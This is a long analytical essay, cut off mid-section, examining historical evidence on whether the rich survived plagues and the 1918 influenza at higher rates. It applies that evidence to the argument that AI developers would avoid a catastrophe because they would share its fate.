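# Wealth and status as predictors of survival in pandemics, famines and wars, and what they imply for AI catastrophes

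## The question and how unequal survival is measured

Epidemics, famines and wars rarely kill every part of a population at the same rate. When death rates rise or fall with wealth or status, demographers call the pattern a mortality gradient, and they have looked for one in disasters from the Black Death to COVID-19. Wealth here means what a person owns or earns, and status means rank, office or class. The two usually go together, but one can improve a person's chance of survival while the other reduces it.

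Many AI researchers and executives think that advanced AI could kill a large part of humanity. Evidence on who survives disasters bears on the shared-fate argument, which holds that AI developers will avoid such a catastrophe because they would die in it too. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the online supplement to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, says many readers will ask why anyone would build an AI that would kill everyone, including its builders.

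People usually answer that the builders would die too, but that this would not stop them. *If Anyone Builds It* points to inventors killed by their own work, such as the Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier, who died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues on economic grounds that most of the harm from extinction falls on other people, so a developer who thinks a new model has a 1% chance of causing it may still release the model if cancelling the project would wreck their career. A developer who expects a rival to release it anyway has even less reason to hold back.

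A different reply disputes the premise. The founders, senior executives and large shareholders of the leading AI companies (AI insiders) might expect to survive a disaster that kills a great many other people. If they are right, such a disaster would not necessarily kill them, and the argument fails for every disaster that the rich can survive.

This reply relies on the common belief that the very rich survive catastrophes. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the ultra-wealthy have insulated themselves from catastrophe throughout history and expect their bunkers, islands and guards to save them again, and that "in most cases, they are right." The essay argues that an AI trying to cause human extinction would be the exception, because it would hunt down everyone, so it accepts that wealth would offer protection in milder catastrophes. It treats the historical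 claim as common knowledge, but the claim can be checked against parish registers, tax rolls, censuses and casualty lists, which show, with gaps, who died in past disasters.

A non-extinction catastrophe is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people today, and leaves survivors. The threshold comes from the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and asked subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range prediction) about events that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of such an event by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Subtracting one median from another is inexact, but both groups seem to have thought that a catastrophe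 would more likely than not leave survivors. The forecasts predate ChatGPT, so the probabilities are more dated than the definition.

### Where money can act

A person's chance of dying in a disaster is the product of three chances:

P(death) = P(exposure) × P(harm, given exposure) × P(death, given harm)

Exposure is contact with the cause of death, such as infection, hunger or a bombed district. Money lowers exposure by letting people move away from the danger, live in a less crowded home or work from home. Good food, a vaccine or a thick ceiling makes harm less likely once people are exposed, and doctors, nursing and medicines make death less likely once they are harmed. For an infectious disease, the risk of death at this last stage is the case fatality, the share of infected people who die.

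Suppose half of a city is exposed to a disease, half of those exposed catch it, and a fifth of the infected die. The death rate is then 5%. A family that halves its chance of exposure by living on a quiet street, and halves its case fatality through good nursing, lowers its risk of death to 1.25%. If nursing makes no difference to this disease, the family's risk is 2.5%. If the infection reaches every house in the city, living on a quiet street gives the family no protection.

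Historians disagree about which factor mattered most in the past. Bengtsson, Dribe and Helgertz describe one camp in *When Did the Health Gradient Emerge?* (2020). This camp holds that class differences used to be small, or even reversed, because the leading diseases were so virulent that survival depended on where people lived and hardly at all on diet or medical care. Less virulent diseases, including measles, tuberculosis and diarrhoea, did kill malnourished people more readily.

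### Relative risk, absolute risk and excess deaths

Absolute risk is a group's probability of dying over a given period. Relative risk is that probability divided by another group's over the same period. People often confuse the two when making claims about the rich in disasters.

A very large relative gap in death rates can be a small absolute gap in survival. *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Health Inequalities* (Phelan, Link and Tehranifar, 2010) gives age-adjusted death rates for Americans aged 25 to 64 in 2005. Among men with less than twelve years of school, 821 in every 100,000 died that year, compared with 249 among men with more than twelve years. The less educated men were 3.3 times as likely to die, but their chance of surviving the year was still 99.2%, compared with 99.8% for the more educated men. Women's death rates were lower, at 472 and 165, and the ratio between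 them was slightly smaller, at 2.9.

Ordinary gaps like these also affect death counts in a disaster, so demographers use excess mortality, the number of deaths above what would have been expected without the event. For example, if 20 in every 1,000 people die in a normal year in a poor district and 10 in a rich one, an epidemic might raise the figures to 30 and 15. The poor district's death rate is twice the rich one's during the epidemic, but it was also twice as high before. Its excess mortality is larger in absolute terms, at 10 per 1,000 against 5, but mortality rose by half in both districts. Whether the epidemic "hit the poor harder" therefore depends on whether one compares absolute or relative increases.

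### The same advantage in a larger disaster

Many studies report a hazard ratio, which is one group's death rate at any moment divided by another group's. Bengtsson and colleagues estimate theirs with a standard Cox proportional hazards model, in which class multiplies the death rate by the same factor at every age. A hazard ratio of 0.5 means that people in the favoured group die at half the rate of the others while both groups are at risk.

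It does not mean that they end up half as likely to die. Let m be the share of the general population that a disaster kills, h the insider's hazard ratio and q the insider's own chance of death. The general chance of survival is 1 − m. Multiplying a death rate by h throughout raises the chance of survival to the power h, so the insider survives with probability (1 − m)^h, and

q = 1 − (1 − m)^h

With h at 0.5, the insider's survival chance is simply the square root of everyone else's.

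| General death rate (m) | Insider's chance of death (q) | Relative risk | Percentage points saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.51 | 5 |
| 50% | 29% | 0.59 | 21 |
| 90% | 68% | 0.76 | 22 |

If an insider's death rate is half the general one, their risk is small enough for most people to ignore in a disaster that kills one person in a hundred, but they are still more likely to die than to live in one that kills nine in ten. The relative advantage is the same in both disasters, but the insider faces much more total danger in the second. To get the insider's risk down to 10% when 90% of others die, h would have to be about 0.046, a death rate less than a twentieth of the general one.

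A hazard ratio of 0.5 is only a reasonable guess for illustration. The American education gap among men corresponds to about 0.3, and even that would leave an insider with a 50% chance of dying in the worst case in the table. The formula also assumes a steady advantage, which is wrong for protection that either works completely or fails completely. An insider with an even chance of reaching a perfectly safe refuge has a risk of m/2, or 45% when 90% of others die, which is well below the 68% implied by a hazard ratio of 0.5 but still high.

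### When money has something to buy

How low h can go depends on what protection exists. The best-known account is the theory of fundamental causes, which Link and Phelan built around a failed prediction in *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease* (1995). In 1964 the sociologist Charles Kadushin argued that sanitation and immunization had removed the main links between class and disease, and that poorer Americans no longer fell ill more often than others. But the gap persisted, and by some measures widened, as smoking, diet and exercise replaced bad water and crowding as the main links. Link and Phelan concluded that the gap hardly depends on the particular links, because money, knowledge, power, prestige and social connections help against almost any danger. People who have them learn of new risks sooner, avoid them more easily and cope better once they are ill.

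The theory has a limit that matters for disasters. When nobody knows what causes a disease or how to treat it, resources can't help people avoid or survive it, so the gradient should flatten. Phelan and colleagues give polio as an example. Before Jonas Salk's vaccine, it struck people at every level of wealth, including Franklin Roosevelt. For a short time after the vaccine was introduced, better-off people were more likely to be vaccinated. Mass vaccination then closed the gap by nearly eliminating the disease in the United States.

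Several studies have tested the idea on ordinary deaths. Phelan, in *"Fundamental Causes" of Social Inequalities in Mortality*, used a survey that followed 370,930 Americans for nine years. Two physicians trained in epidemiology rated causes of death by how preventable they were. Status made a marked difference to deaths from highly preventable causes, such as lung cancer and ischaemic heart disease, and less to deaths from causes that medicine could do little about, such as brain cancer. Other research, cited in *Socio-economic inequalities in rates of amenable mortality in Scotland*, found the largest relative gaps in deaths that changes of behaviour could prevent. *No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks* reports no difference in mortality by socioeconomic background among monks, who eat the same food and live under the same roof.

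All this evidence comes from rich countries in normal times, where people have decades to act on what they learn. A fast disaster doesn't allow that time, so it presumably favours people who already have protection when it starts. People can also keep away from a disease without any medical knowledge. Phelan and colleagues note that in a cholera outbreak, people with resources could avoid the places where the disease was rampant. When the cause of a disease is unknown, they therefore lose their advantage in treatment before they lose their advantage in avoiding exposure.

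The theory fits the historical record less well. Swedish records contradict, for adults, the claim by Phelan and colleagues that inequalities in mortality have persisted at similar levels since at least the early nineteenth century. Bengtsson and colleagues followed the inhabitants of five parishes in southern Sweden from 1813 to 2015, adding the port town of Landskrona from 1922, and analysed some 33,000 deaths between the ages of 30 and 89. They found a consistent class gradient in mortality only after 1950 for women and after 1970 for men. Between 1920 and 1949, there was no reliable difference in mortality between workers and white-collar families. In 1990–2015, unskilled workers of both sexes died at about 1.55 times the rate of managers and professionals.

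National data show the same pattern, and the results for men are even stranger. *The long-term development of the mortality gradient* (Dribe and Eriksson, 2025) linked full Swedish censuses to death registers for people born between 1841 and 1920. Among men born before 1901, those in white-collar jobs had the shortest lives. The modern pattern, in which men of higher status live longer, began with those born between 1911 and 1920. Women of higher status lived longer throughout, but by a much smaller margin than today.

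The Swedish gradient appeared alongside the welfare state and cheap medicine, the opposite of what one would expect. Bengtsson and colleagues doubt that health care explains it, since better care should have helped both sexes at about the same time. They suspect habits and stress instead. Until the 1940s the middle and upper classes smoked more than workers did, but they were the first to quit once the danger became clear. Sulfa drugs, which cut pneumonia deaths at once in the early 1940s, cost so little that class made no visible difference to who benefited. A gradient therefore requires effective protection that is scarce enough for money to matter and that the rich actually use.

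Sweden may not be typical. Bengtsson and colleagues cite work that found a class gradient in mortality in parts of the Netherlands through much of the nineteenth century. They also cite a study of Providence, Rhode Island, in 1865, where people too poor to pay tax died at higher rates than taxpayers, although the gap was small for contagious diseases. Average death rates that are similar across classes can also hide large differences in bad years. Before 1865, deaths among the Swedish labouring poor rose with food prices, while deaths among the higher classes did not.

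For the older disasters, this means we can't assume that the elite usually outlived their neighbours in normal years. If the rich died less in a plague, the plague itself probably explains it. By contrast, *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades* (Hagen, Laun and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap in life expectancy between the top and bottom 1% of incomes widened substantially between 1960 and 2021. The rich therefore enter a modern pandemic with a large survival advantage, which will appear in raw death counts whether or not the virus affects them differently.

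### Traps in the data

Age can affect death rates far more than class does. In Sweden in 1900, according to Bengtsson and colleagues, about 6 in every 1,000 men aged 30 to 34 died each year, against 57 in every 1,000 aged 70 to 74. The older men's death rate was more than nine times the younger men's, while the ratio between classes today is about one and a half. Wealthy people tend to be older, so a comparison that ignores age can make wealth appear to increase the risk of death when the real cause is age.

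Flight also distorts measured death rates. Suppose a town has 1,000 rich residents, 400 leave when an epidemic arrives, and 60 of the remaining 600 die. The death rate is 10% among those who stayed and 6% among the original 1,000. Only the 6% figure reflects the benefit of leaving, and it is correct only if all 400 who left survived. The town's records may not include those who fled and died elsewhere. Bengtsson and colleagues say older studies often measured the population at risk poorly. Their own registers avoid this problem by recording moves in and out.

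Many sources cover only part of society. One study of Paris in the 1860s took ages at death from marriage certificates, which named the parents of the bride and groom, so it missed adults without a marrying child. Modern registers are also incomplete. In the Swedish data for 1970–2015, men with no recorded occupation, many of whom were probably on disability pensions, died at nearly twice the rate of lower-skilled workers. Leaving these men out makes the bottom of the scale look healthier than it was.

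The gap in the evidence that matters most for AI insiders is at the top of the social scale. In the Swedish parishes before 1865, higher white-collar families made up about 1.5% of the male sample, or roughly 500 person-years of observation, in which about a dozen deaths would be expected. Bengtsson and colleagues estimate that these men died at 1.25 times the rate of lower-skilled workers, but with so few deaths the figure is statistically indistinguishable from no difference. These men were managers and professionals, not comparable to the founder of a large technology company. Data on the very richest are scarcer still, and most evidence about "the rich" in disasters concerns the richest tenth or fifth of a population, whose means of escape were much more limited than a billionaire's.

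## Leaving early and living apart: plague, 1348 to 1666

Plague is an infection with the bacterium *Yersinia pestis*. It reached Europe in late 1347, and by 1352 its first wave, the Black Death, had killed between 35% and 60% of the people of Europe and the Mediterranean. Alfani, Bonetti and Fochesato (2023), in *Pandemics and socio-economic status*, call these the highest death rates ever recorded in the region. Plague then returned repeatedly for more than three centuries. It is the best historical test of whether wealth protects people when a disaster kills a large share of the population. Because it struck some cities repeatedly, historians can also track how the advantage of the rich changed over time.

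### How plague spread and what the rich could do

Doctors could do very little for people who caught plague. Even today, strong, carefully nursed patients would have only about a one in three chance of survival without antibiotics, according to a summary of research on London's plagues published by CEPR, a network of economists. Rich families could therefore do much more to avoid infection than to survive it. In the Swiss city of Basel, the physician Felix Platter recorded deaths and recoveries during the plague of 1610–11. Historians working from his report estimate that half the population fell ill and 62% of the sick died, which amounted to about 30% of the population.

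Researchers still disagree about how plague spread between people. In the traditional account, rats carried the bacterium and their fleas passed it to humans. But nobody who lived through the early plagues described large numbers of dying rats, and the Black Death devastated Iceland, which had no rats. Most specialists now accept that human fleas and body lice could also carry plague directly between people, CEPR reports.

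Both routes favoured people with space and solid walls. *Living standards and plague in London, 1560–1665* (Cummins, Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2016) cites research on the Saxon town of Freiberg, where the rich parishes lost fewer people in 1613, apparently because stone houses kept out rats and their fleas. Fleas and lice spread most easily where people share beds and rooms. In the Italian town of Nonantola in 1630, people who lived in larger groups were more likely to die, even after researchers allowed for other differences. Wealth was less reliable in keeping people clean. Samuel Pepys, a prosperous naval official, found more than twenty lice on his head and body one day in 1669.

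The other defence was to leave. Physicians commonly advised people to go quickly, go far and come back late, and plague usually spread slowly enough for people to leave in time. In London's four largest epidemics, deaths grew by about 50% a week, so they doubled about every twelve days. CEPR compares this with growth of 33% a day in COVID-19 outbreaks, a doubling time of less than two and a half days. A London plague typically began in the poorest parishes in May and took until late summer to cover the city.

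To flee, a family needed somewhere to go and an income that didn't depend on turning up for work. It also had to leave before the authorities closed the roads. Italian states posted guards at borders, mountain passes and city gates, and turned away anyone from a place on the list of infected towns. Carmagnola, a city of 7,600 people in north-western Italy, had plague from late April 1630, lost control of it in June and was under a ban from early July, before deaths peaked in August. A family that waited until August would have had to seek entry to other towns as residents of a banned city.

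### Did the Black Death spare the rich?

The older view is that the Black Death killed rich and poor alike. A monk in Cologne wrote that it took nobles and commoners, paupers and the powerful without distinction. Alfani, in *Epidemics, inequality and poverty in preindustrial and early industrial times*, says scholars still usually treat it as the best example of a disaster that cut across all classes.

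English records suggest otherwise. Roughly a quarter of great landholders died, according to estimates that rely mainly on the inquiries royal officials held when a tenant of the crown died. Estimates for parish clergy, based on bishops' records of appointments to vacant parishes, are between 40% and 45%. The Black Death killed about half of England's population, according to *More continuity than change following the Black Death epidemic in medieval Cambridge* (Robb, Dittmar and Inskip, 2025). If all these figures are right, the landholders had a hazard ratio of about 0.4 compared with the general population, and the clergy one of about 0.7 to 0.9. Priests had a secure living and a house, but they had to visit the dying, which probably removed most of the benefit.

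The historian Ole Benedictow objects that the landholder figures are unrepresentative, because great landholders were few, rich and mostly adult. This is a good reason not to estimate England's death toll from them, but it doesn't count against a link between class and survival. If the landholders are unrepresentative because they were rich, then wealth made a difference. A better reason to be cautious about the link is that the groups also differed in age and sex, and nobody can fully correct for that with fourteenth-century documents.

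The largest body of evidence on the elite comes from noble family trees. Alfani cites the economic historian Neil Cummins, who concluded from them that plague killed nobles at a lower rate than the general population between 1348 and 1700. Cummins used trees digitised by the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints to study 115,650 people who were born between 800 and 1800 and lived past 20. For each year he divided the number of deaths by the average for the five years before and after. This index never reached 2 in the thirteenth century. After plague arrived, it passed 2 in eight separate years, including 1349, 1361 and 1563, though the cause in one of them, 1415, was the battle of Agincourt. Plague typically raised deaths among nobles to 1.5 to 2 times the normal level. In Siena in 1363, by comparison, burials were almost thirty times normal.

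The gap is too large to take at face value. If 3% of adult nobles died in an ordinary year, doubling that rate would kill 6%, far fewer than the quarter estimated for English landholders. The method probably explains much of the difference. The index pools nobles from all over Europe, but plague reached different regions in different years, so in any given year many of the people counted were nowhere near it. The baseline for 1349 also includes other years of the Black Death. And families that plague wiped out were less likely to appear in genealogies compiled centuries later. All these problems make plague look milder among nobles than it was. The family trees support the claim that nobles died at a lower rate than other people, but they can't establish how much lower.

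Cummins also found that rank within the nobility had no consistent effect on the odds that a death fell in a plague season. Dukes seem to have been no safer than baronets, which suggests that whatever protected nobles, such as a country house, was something nearly all of them had. The odds of dying in a plague season were at least 16% higher for noblewomen than for noblemen, and it isn't clear why.

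Plague killed some rulers and members of their families and spared others. Alfonso XI of Castile died of it in 1350, in camp with his army at the siege of Gibraltar. Pope Clement VI survived the epidemic in Avignon, where he is said to have sat in seclusion between two large fires. Edward III of England also survived, but his daughter Joan died in Bordeaux in 1348 on her way to be married in Castile. In 1665 Charles II moved his court out of London, and no member of the English royal family died of plague after 1500. These cases are too few to establish a death rate, but Alfonso's siege and Joan's journey show that high rank sometimes took people towards an epidemic.

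### Frailty and recovery

Wealth might also have helped by making people healthier before plague arrived. Illness and hunger earlier in life leave marks on bones and teeth, and in 2008 Sharon DeWitte and James Wood used skeletons from plague cemeteries to show that the Black Death was more likely to kill people who were already frail. Alfani points out, however, that frailty depended far more on age than on social position, so this finding doesn't establish that the poor were more likely to die than the rich.

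A scrap of parchment from the English village of Warboys is rare evidence of people who recovered. The village belonged to Ramsey Abbey, whose tenants had to work on the abbey's land but could take up to a year and a day off when ill. Brown and Owen, in *What a list of Black Death survivors reveals*, describe a list of 22 tenants who missed work through sickness between late April and early August 1349, compared with two or three in a normal summer. The list doesn't name the disease, but the timing makes plague by far the most likely cause. One man returned after a week, two people returned after nine weeks, and three-quarters were back within a month. At least 14 of the 22 appear in later records, which shows that most survived their illness.

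Tenants with larger holdings are over-represented on the list. Brown and Owen suggest that better living standards may have helped them recover, perhaps by protecting them from secondary infections. The number of small tenements owing labour also fell more sharply after the outbreak than the number of large ones, which is consistent with poorer tenants dying instead of recovering.

But the list covers only people who owed labour services, which leaves out most women, children and landless labourers. Larger holdings owed more work, so the abbey's officials had more reason to record their tenants' absences. There is also no count of how many people in each group caught plague. A list with many prosperous survivors could mean that prosperous people were more likely to recover, or that more of them fell ill, for instance because they lived closer to livestock and fleas. The researchers say they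 cannot establish a link between wealth and survival from 22 names.

### London's rich move out of reach

The evidence improves in the sixteenth century, when parishes began to keep registers. Cummins and colleagues used about 930,000 burials and 630,000 baptisms from 118 of London's 130 parishes to track plague in the city between 1560 and 1665. They estimate that the sample includes more than 80% of deaths there.

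Registers rarely gave a cause of death, and contemporaries under-reported plague and confused it with typhus. The researchers therefore ignored stated causes. They divided all the deaths in a plague year by the median number in the previous five years, so a value of 5 means five times as many people died as usual. Where a register was missing, they estimated burials from the pattern in other parishes and years. For the worst plagues, when some clerks gave up recording individual burials, they used the totals in the Bills of Mortality. They identified rich parishes from a 1638 survey that shows how many households lived in property worth at least £20 a year in rent.

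The table gives the resulting multiples for the six main plagues.

| Plague year | Rich parishes inside the walls | Poorer parishes inside the walls | Parishes just outside the walls | Outlying parishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1563 | 7.7 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 1593 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 1603 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| 1625 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 1636 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1665 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |

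In 1563 the rich centre had the largest increase in deaths of any part of the city. (CEPR gives a lower figure for the central parishes, 6.3, but it is still the highest.) By 1665 the centre had the smallest increase, about half that of the parishes just outside the walls. The plagues of 1563, 1603, 1625 and 1665 each killed about a fifth of the city, so the disease had not become weaker.

Tax records show that prosperous Londoners were scattered fairly widely across the city in 1582 but had gathered in a block of central parishes by 1638. Plague usually took hold in the poor northern suburbs, spread around the outside of the walls and entered the centre last. In 1665 it took about eight weeks to spread through the northern parishes. People in the centre had time to prepare or leave, and they had fewer poor and crowded neighbours to catch it from. They were also replacing wooden houses with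 brick ones. Cummins and colleagues suggest that both the brick houses and the growing distance between rich and poor reduced deaths, but they can't separate the two effects.

Flight also explains part of the improvement. Nobody counted the people who left, so the researchers used baptisms as a rough measure of how many remained. In the rich central parishes, baptisms fell about as much in 1665 as in 1625, although fewer people died there in 1665, which suggests that more families had left. The multiples compare burials with their normal level, when all residents were at home, so they count everyone who fled as a survivor, including those who died elsewhere. CEPR still attributes most of the improvement to lower death rates among those who stayed.

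These multiples compare plague deaths with deaths in a normal year, and the rich parishes were healthier to begin with. Between 1565 and 1592 there were 45 child deaths for every 100 baptisms inside the walls, compared with 67 outside. A high multiple of a low normal rate can still mean fewer deaths per head, so the rich may not have fared worse than the poor even in 1563. In 1665 the multiple was lower in the centre. If the normal death rate had been 3% everywhere, the 1665 figures would imply that about 10% of people died in the rich parishes and 20% in those just outside the walls. The true gap was probably wider, because the normal rate was also lower in the centre. But rich parishes were full of servants and apprentices, and parish totals don't show whether masters died less often than the people who worked for them.

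In other cities, plague began to hit the poor harder than the rich at different times. In Dijon the richest districts were relatively safe as early as the plagues of 1400 and 1428, and in Milan plague was concentrated in the poor quarters in 1523. According to Alfani, many studies find that plague increasingly became a disease of the poor from the fifteenth century. London in 1563 doesn't fit this pattern, probably because its rich still lived close to its poor.

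The Black Death hit most of Europe within a few years, so a family that fled in 1349 was likely to meet plague wherever it went. Cummins and colleagues find that later outbreaks rarely peaked together across the continent, and by the seventeenth century a rich Londoner could reach a healthy county in a day or two.

### The people who could not stop working

In 2026 archaeologists published a study of people at the other end of the social scale. Four graves beside a former monastery in Basel, next to the city hospital, held 15 people who had died at about the same time. A clay pipe by a maker active in the 1670s helped date the burials to the last Swiss outbreak, in the late 1660s. The researchers tested teeth from ten of the dead and found plague DNA in five. The average age at death was 17.7, but even some of the youngest had worn spinal joints, and every skeleton with suitable teeth had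 enamel defects, which form when a child is ill or underfed.

Antiquity's *No great equaliser* (2026) concludes that young labourers were the most likely to die in early modern plagues. Laura Rindlisbacher, who led the research, says citizenship and reputation affected who could count on help. She also calls the strain of work one of the most important factors in vulnerability, because people who must work to survive cannot avoid danger, however deadly the disease. CEPR makes the same point about London, where all but the very rich had to work as usual or starve.

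The explanation is convincing, but the graves are weak evidence for it. Fifteen burials beside a hospital cannot show whether labourers died at higher rates than merchants. That would require knowing how many of each lived in Basel and how many of each died. The hospital also admitted only citizens of the city and its territory and people whose employers would pay, so the graves may not even represent the city's poor.

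### When the councillors died too

In seventeenth-century Italy, rank protected people much less. Plague killed 30 to 35% of northern Italy's population in 1629–31 and struck the centre and south in 1656–57. Alfani (2017) puts the average death rate in Italian cities over the two waves at around 400 per 1,000, twice the rate in a major London plague.

City councils kept lists of members, so historians know how many died. In Genoa, plague killed 40% of the members of the two governing councils in 1656–57, the same as the average for all inhabitants of the cities affected. Their position therefore protected them only if Genoa as a whole did worse than the average city. In Venice, close to 20% of the Great Council, the assembly of the city's nobles, died in 1630. This was well below both the regional death rate and the urban average, and corresponds to a hazard ratio of between 0.4 and 0.6.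 Councillors were adult men, and plague killed adults more readily than children, so their relative survival in both cities would probably look somewhat better if they were compared with men of their own age.

One reason for the heavier losses is that northern Italians had fewer safe places to go. The plain around Milan did not offer the refuge that the English countryside did. Alfani notes that all the English plagues of the seventeenth century together killed the equivalent of 8 to 10% of the country's population in 1600. The Italian plague of 1629–31 alone killed more than three times that share of northern Italy's population.

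Another reason is that some of the elite stayed to govern. Carmagnola gave the job of keeping plague out to its two richest citizens, Ottavio Maghino and Francesco Albertino. Maghino died, along with his wife and two of their servants. An earlier historian of the city, whom Alfani and colleagues quote, wrote that the plague struck blindly at the rich and powerful, but added that its rich victims were those who had not fled. In Nonantola, too, researchers found no significant difference in death rates between households with titles and those without.

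### The rich and the isolation hospital

Carmagnola is the best-documented case of wealthy people harming themselves by trying to protect themselves. The city lost about a quarter of its population. It set up a *lazzaretto*, an isolation hospital of wooden huts around a convent outside the walls, and required the whole household to enter when one person fell ill. Of the 1,583 people admitted, 28% died, compared with about 55% in Florence's plague hospital in the same epidemic. The rate was lower partly because most people were healthy when they entered.

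Alfani and colleagues linked the hospital's register to the list of plague deaths and to a tax that sorted households into six classes by income. Classes 1 to 3 were landowners, merchants, officials and leading artisans. Households in class 6 were too poor to pay the tax. The researchers could trace 677 patients across these records.

They first asked whether the rich obeyed the rule. If each person has the same chance p of being the first in the household to bring plague home, larger households are more likely to be affected. With an average of λ people in addition to the head, the chance that a household escapes is

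P(spared) = (1 − p) × e^(−λp)

The researchers set p at 0.075. In the area that included the walled city, households in the top three classes averaged 5.2 members, so the formula predicts that 33% would enter the hospital, and 33% did. But too few people came from each household. In the outlying districts, admitted households from these classes should have averaged 6.5 people but averaged only 3.0, even including those who died at home. The shortfall was 3.5 people per household, compared with 1.8 among the poorest in the same districts. In the area including the walled city, the first and last admissions from a household were an average of 19 days apart in the top three classes and 4 days apart in the poorest.

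Rich families therefore seem to have sent some members and kept others back, or sent them late. Their bigger houses may have given them room to quarantine at home, and the researchers suspect these families also had the influence to get exceptions from officials. No document records such a deal, since it would have broken the rules.

The researchers then asked who survived inside the hospital. The register does not record who was infected, so they inferred this from the length of each stay. Patients who never showed symptoms left after exactly 30 days. Those who arrived sick and recovered had to stay another 30 days after getting better, so they usually left after 31 to 50 days. Patients who died within 30 days had probably arrived infected. Later deaths, and discharges after more than 50 days, suggested an infection caught in the hospital.

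Among the patients classed as infected, the poorest did best.

| Income class | Infected patients | Survived | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 (richest) | 99 | 33 | 33% |
| 4 | 89 | 37 | 42% |
| 5 | 199 | 73 | 37% |
| 6 (poorest) | 34 | 19 | 56% |

The statistical evidence for this result is weak. The main analysis of infected patients covers 414 people, only about 34 of them from the poorest class. After adjustment for age and sex, the poorest patients' odds of survival were about 2.2 times those of class 5, but the 95% confidence interval is 0.98 to 4.8, which includes the possibility of no advantage. In most versions of the analysis, the result is significant only at the looser 10% level. The richest patients did slightly worse than class 5, but chance could easily explain the difference. There is therefore some evidence that the poorest had an advantage inside the hospital,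 but almost none that the rich did worse than the middling classes.

Selection could also account for some of the advantage. Only 13% of the poorest households entered the hospital, about half the share the formula predicts, probably because many of their members lived alone and died at home before anyone came for them. The poor people who reached the hospital may have been the ones with relatives to look after them.

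Alfani and colleagues nonetheless have a plausible explanation. The hospital gave everyone food and clean water, which the poor would have lacked at home during an epidemic, and the huts gave them more space than their houses did. Officials sent the poor in promptly because they regarded them as likely spreaders. The rich feared the hospital and used their influence to stay out, so some arrived late, weakened by days of illness at home with nobody well enough to nurse them.

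If this is right, public care was better than anything the rich could arrange privately, and their influence left them worse off. That care depended on a hospital with spare room and a city that kept it supplied, and even there it did not reach everyone. Italian cities commonly expelled beggars at the first fear of plague, and these people, who received no hospital care, probably died in very large numbers.

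## Housing, health and earlier infection: the 1918 influenza

The influenza pandemic of 1918–19, often called the Spanish flu, infected about a third of the world's population. It killed 50 to 100 million people, or 2.5 to 5% of everyone alive, according to *Race and 1918 Influenza Pandemic in the United States*. In some places it killed a fifth of the population. In northern Europe it came in three waves: a mild one in the summer of 1918, a far deadlier one that autumn and a smaller one in 1919. Death rates rose most among people aged 20 to 40, whom influenza normally spares.

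The rich had few of the defences that had worked against plague. They had much less time to leave. In Kristiania (now Oslo), the first scattered cases appeared on 15 June 1918 and deaths peaked in mid-July. Money could also buy little effective treatment. Mamelund (2004), in *An egalitarian disease?*, points out that doctors had no effective vaccine or antiviral drug, and that hospital patients did not seem to survive more often than people nursed at home by their families. Most victims died of complications, usually pneumonia, and antibiotics did not yet exist.

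The theory of fundamental causes predicts a weak gradient under these conditions, and for decades many historians thought there was none. Mamelund, Shelley-Egan and Rogeberg (2021), in *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza*, trace this view to social historians writing between 1970 and 1990, who argued that the virus spread so easily that it affected everyone equally. Supporters of this view pointed out that the King of Spain fell ill and Prince Erik of Sweden died at 29. But their studies mostly described totals for whole populations, which cannot separate the effect of class from that of age or district. Mamelund suspects they also confused the risk of catching influenza, which varied only moderately with class, with the risk of dying from it.

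### Two parishes in Kristiania

To test the idea on individuals, Mamelund chose two areas at opposite ends of Kristiania's social scale. In Frogner, in the west, 57% of people had a bathroom at home, 42% lived in a household with servants, and there were 1.1 people to a room. In Grønland-Wexels, in the east, the figures were 2%, 6% and 2.3. The city took a census every February, so Mamelund could link the 1918 and 1919 censuses to the death register and follow about 47,000 people through the summer and autumn waves. Influenza and its complications killed 81 people in Frogner, roughly 0.4% of those living there, and 169 in Grønland-Wexels, roughly 0.7%.

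In the 2004 analysis, the professional and white-collar classes had a death rate about 30% lower than manual workers of the same age, sex and marital status. Where people lived seemed to matter at least as much. Residents of the eastern parish died at a 60% higher rate than residents of Frogner, even after Mamelund allowed for class, and class made no significant difference within either parish. In the final version, published in 2006, only apartment size and the social standing of the district, not occupational class, had significant effects of their own.

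Frogner's servants may explain part of this result. Mamelund counted them as working class, and they made up most of the parish's working class, but they lived in their employers' homes. If good housing and a healthy district protected people, a maid in Frogner would have shared some of her employer's advantage. This is only a guess, since 81 deaths are too few to rule out a real difference between employers and servants.

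It isn't clear how a larger apartment saved lives. Fewer people to a room should mean fewer infections, but apartment size also reflects income, and therefore food and health before the pandemic. Poor nutrition barely raises the risk of catching influenza but leaves people more vulnerable to the bacterial infections that often follow. Across the city's 20 parishes, the share of underweight schoolchildren predicted influenza deaths somewhat better than crowding did. Tuberculosis, which made influenza more dangerous, killed more than three times as many people per head in Grønland as in Frogner. Poorer people were also less able to stay in bed until they recovered. Mamelund could not separate these explanations because he had no records of each person's earlier illnesses.

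### A whole country, without a smooth gradient

In *Social Class and Excess Mortality in Sweden During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, Bengtsson, Dribe and Eriksson (2018) studied people aged 30 to 59 across Sweden. They took occupations from the 1910 census and linked them to about 70% of the deaths in this age group. The death records gave no causes, so they compared deaths from all causes between July 1918 and June 1919 with those in the previous three and a half years. They adjusted for age, family, migration, county and whether people lived in a town.

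The table gives the increase in each class's death rate during the pandemic year. For most women, class means the husband's occupation.

| Class | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White-collar | 62% | 60% |
| Skilled workers | 69% | 55% |
| Low-skilled workers | 110% | 78% |
| Unskilled workers | 83% | 75% |
| Farmers | 44% | 64% |

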